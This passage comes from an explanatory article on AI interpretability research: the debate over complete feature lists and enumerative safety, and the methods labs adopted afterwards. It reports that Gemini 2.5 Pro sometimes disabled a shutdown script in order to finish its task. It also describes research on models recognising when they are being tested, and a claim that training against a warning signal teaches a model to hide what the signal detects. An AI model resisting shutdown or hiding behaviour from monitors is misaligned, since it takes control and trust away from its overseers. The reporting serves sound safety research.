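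A commenter objected that the goal of full understanding is unattainable, because an AI system takes in much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which is what enumerative safety requires. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefits justify the attempt.

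Others defended ambitious research for different reasons. One commenter on Gao's post argued that training against a simple warning signal encourages the model to hide what the signal detects, and that a deeper understanding might hold up better. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that anyone could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compared the field's situation to a transformation in 17th-century Venetian glassmaking. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and they call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, but they disagree with its defenders about how many people should work on it.

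Elhage and colleagues bear more responsibility for the goal of a complete list of features than for the other two ideas, because they proposed it themselves. They were also open about its difficulties. Their toy experiments gave no evidence that a complete list was achievable, since they had written the list before training began.

The program's researchers wanted to make a claim about everything a model might do, and the pragmatic approach does not offer another way to do that. Lindsey's team could suppress test recognition because they already suspected it, and their success does not rule out other dangerous mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues think researchers can do a great deal for safety without such a guarantee. If they are right, the program did not need the guarantee it sought, but if they are wrong, its goal was sound and it lacked a method that could reach it.

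### What researchers turned to

The large laboratories have not settled on one replacement for dictionaries. Google DeepMind's team often starts by reading a model's written reasoning. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they saw no need to examine its activations.

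Nanda and colleagues still value sparse autoencoders for discovery but have become warier of toy models. They think toy models differ so much from frontier systems that researchers can easily end up explaining quirks that don't generalise. They make an exception for projects with an especially convincing link to a real problem, and they list superposition among the topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures.

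At Anthropic, Lindsey's team of five explores new models with latents, probes and steering, and usually looks for a practical test only after finding something interesting. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that choosing such a test at the start can be a distraction. His team's work on models recognizing when they are being tested began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use.

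Gao wants to continue with weight-sparse models and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He thinks recurring patterns in that model could help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2, so a method that is too inefficient for frontier models could still be useful. He also considers attribution graphs and parameter decomposition promising. He notes that his views are not necessarily those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

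*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each get something right and miss something. Some researchers have moved further from dictionaries by training a second language model to describe activations in words. This lets them ask a question and read an answer instead of searching through millions of latents. But they can't trace which part of an activation led to which words, and the second model may describe something the activation does not contain.
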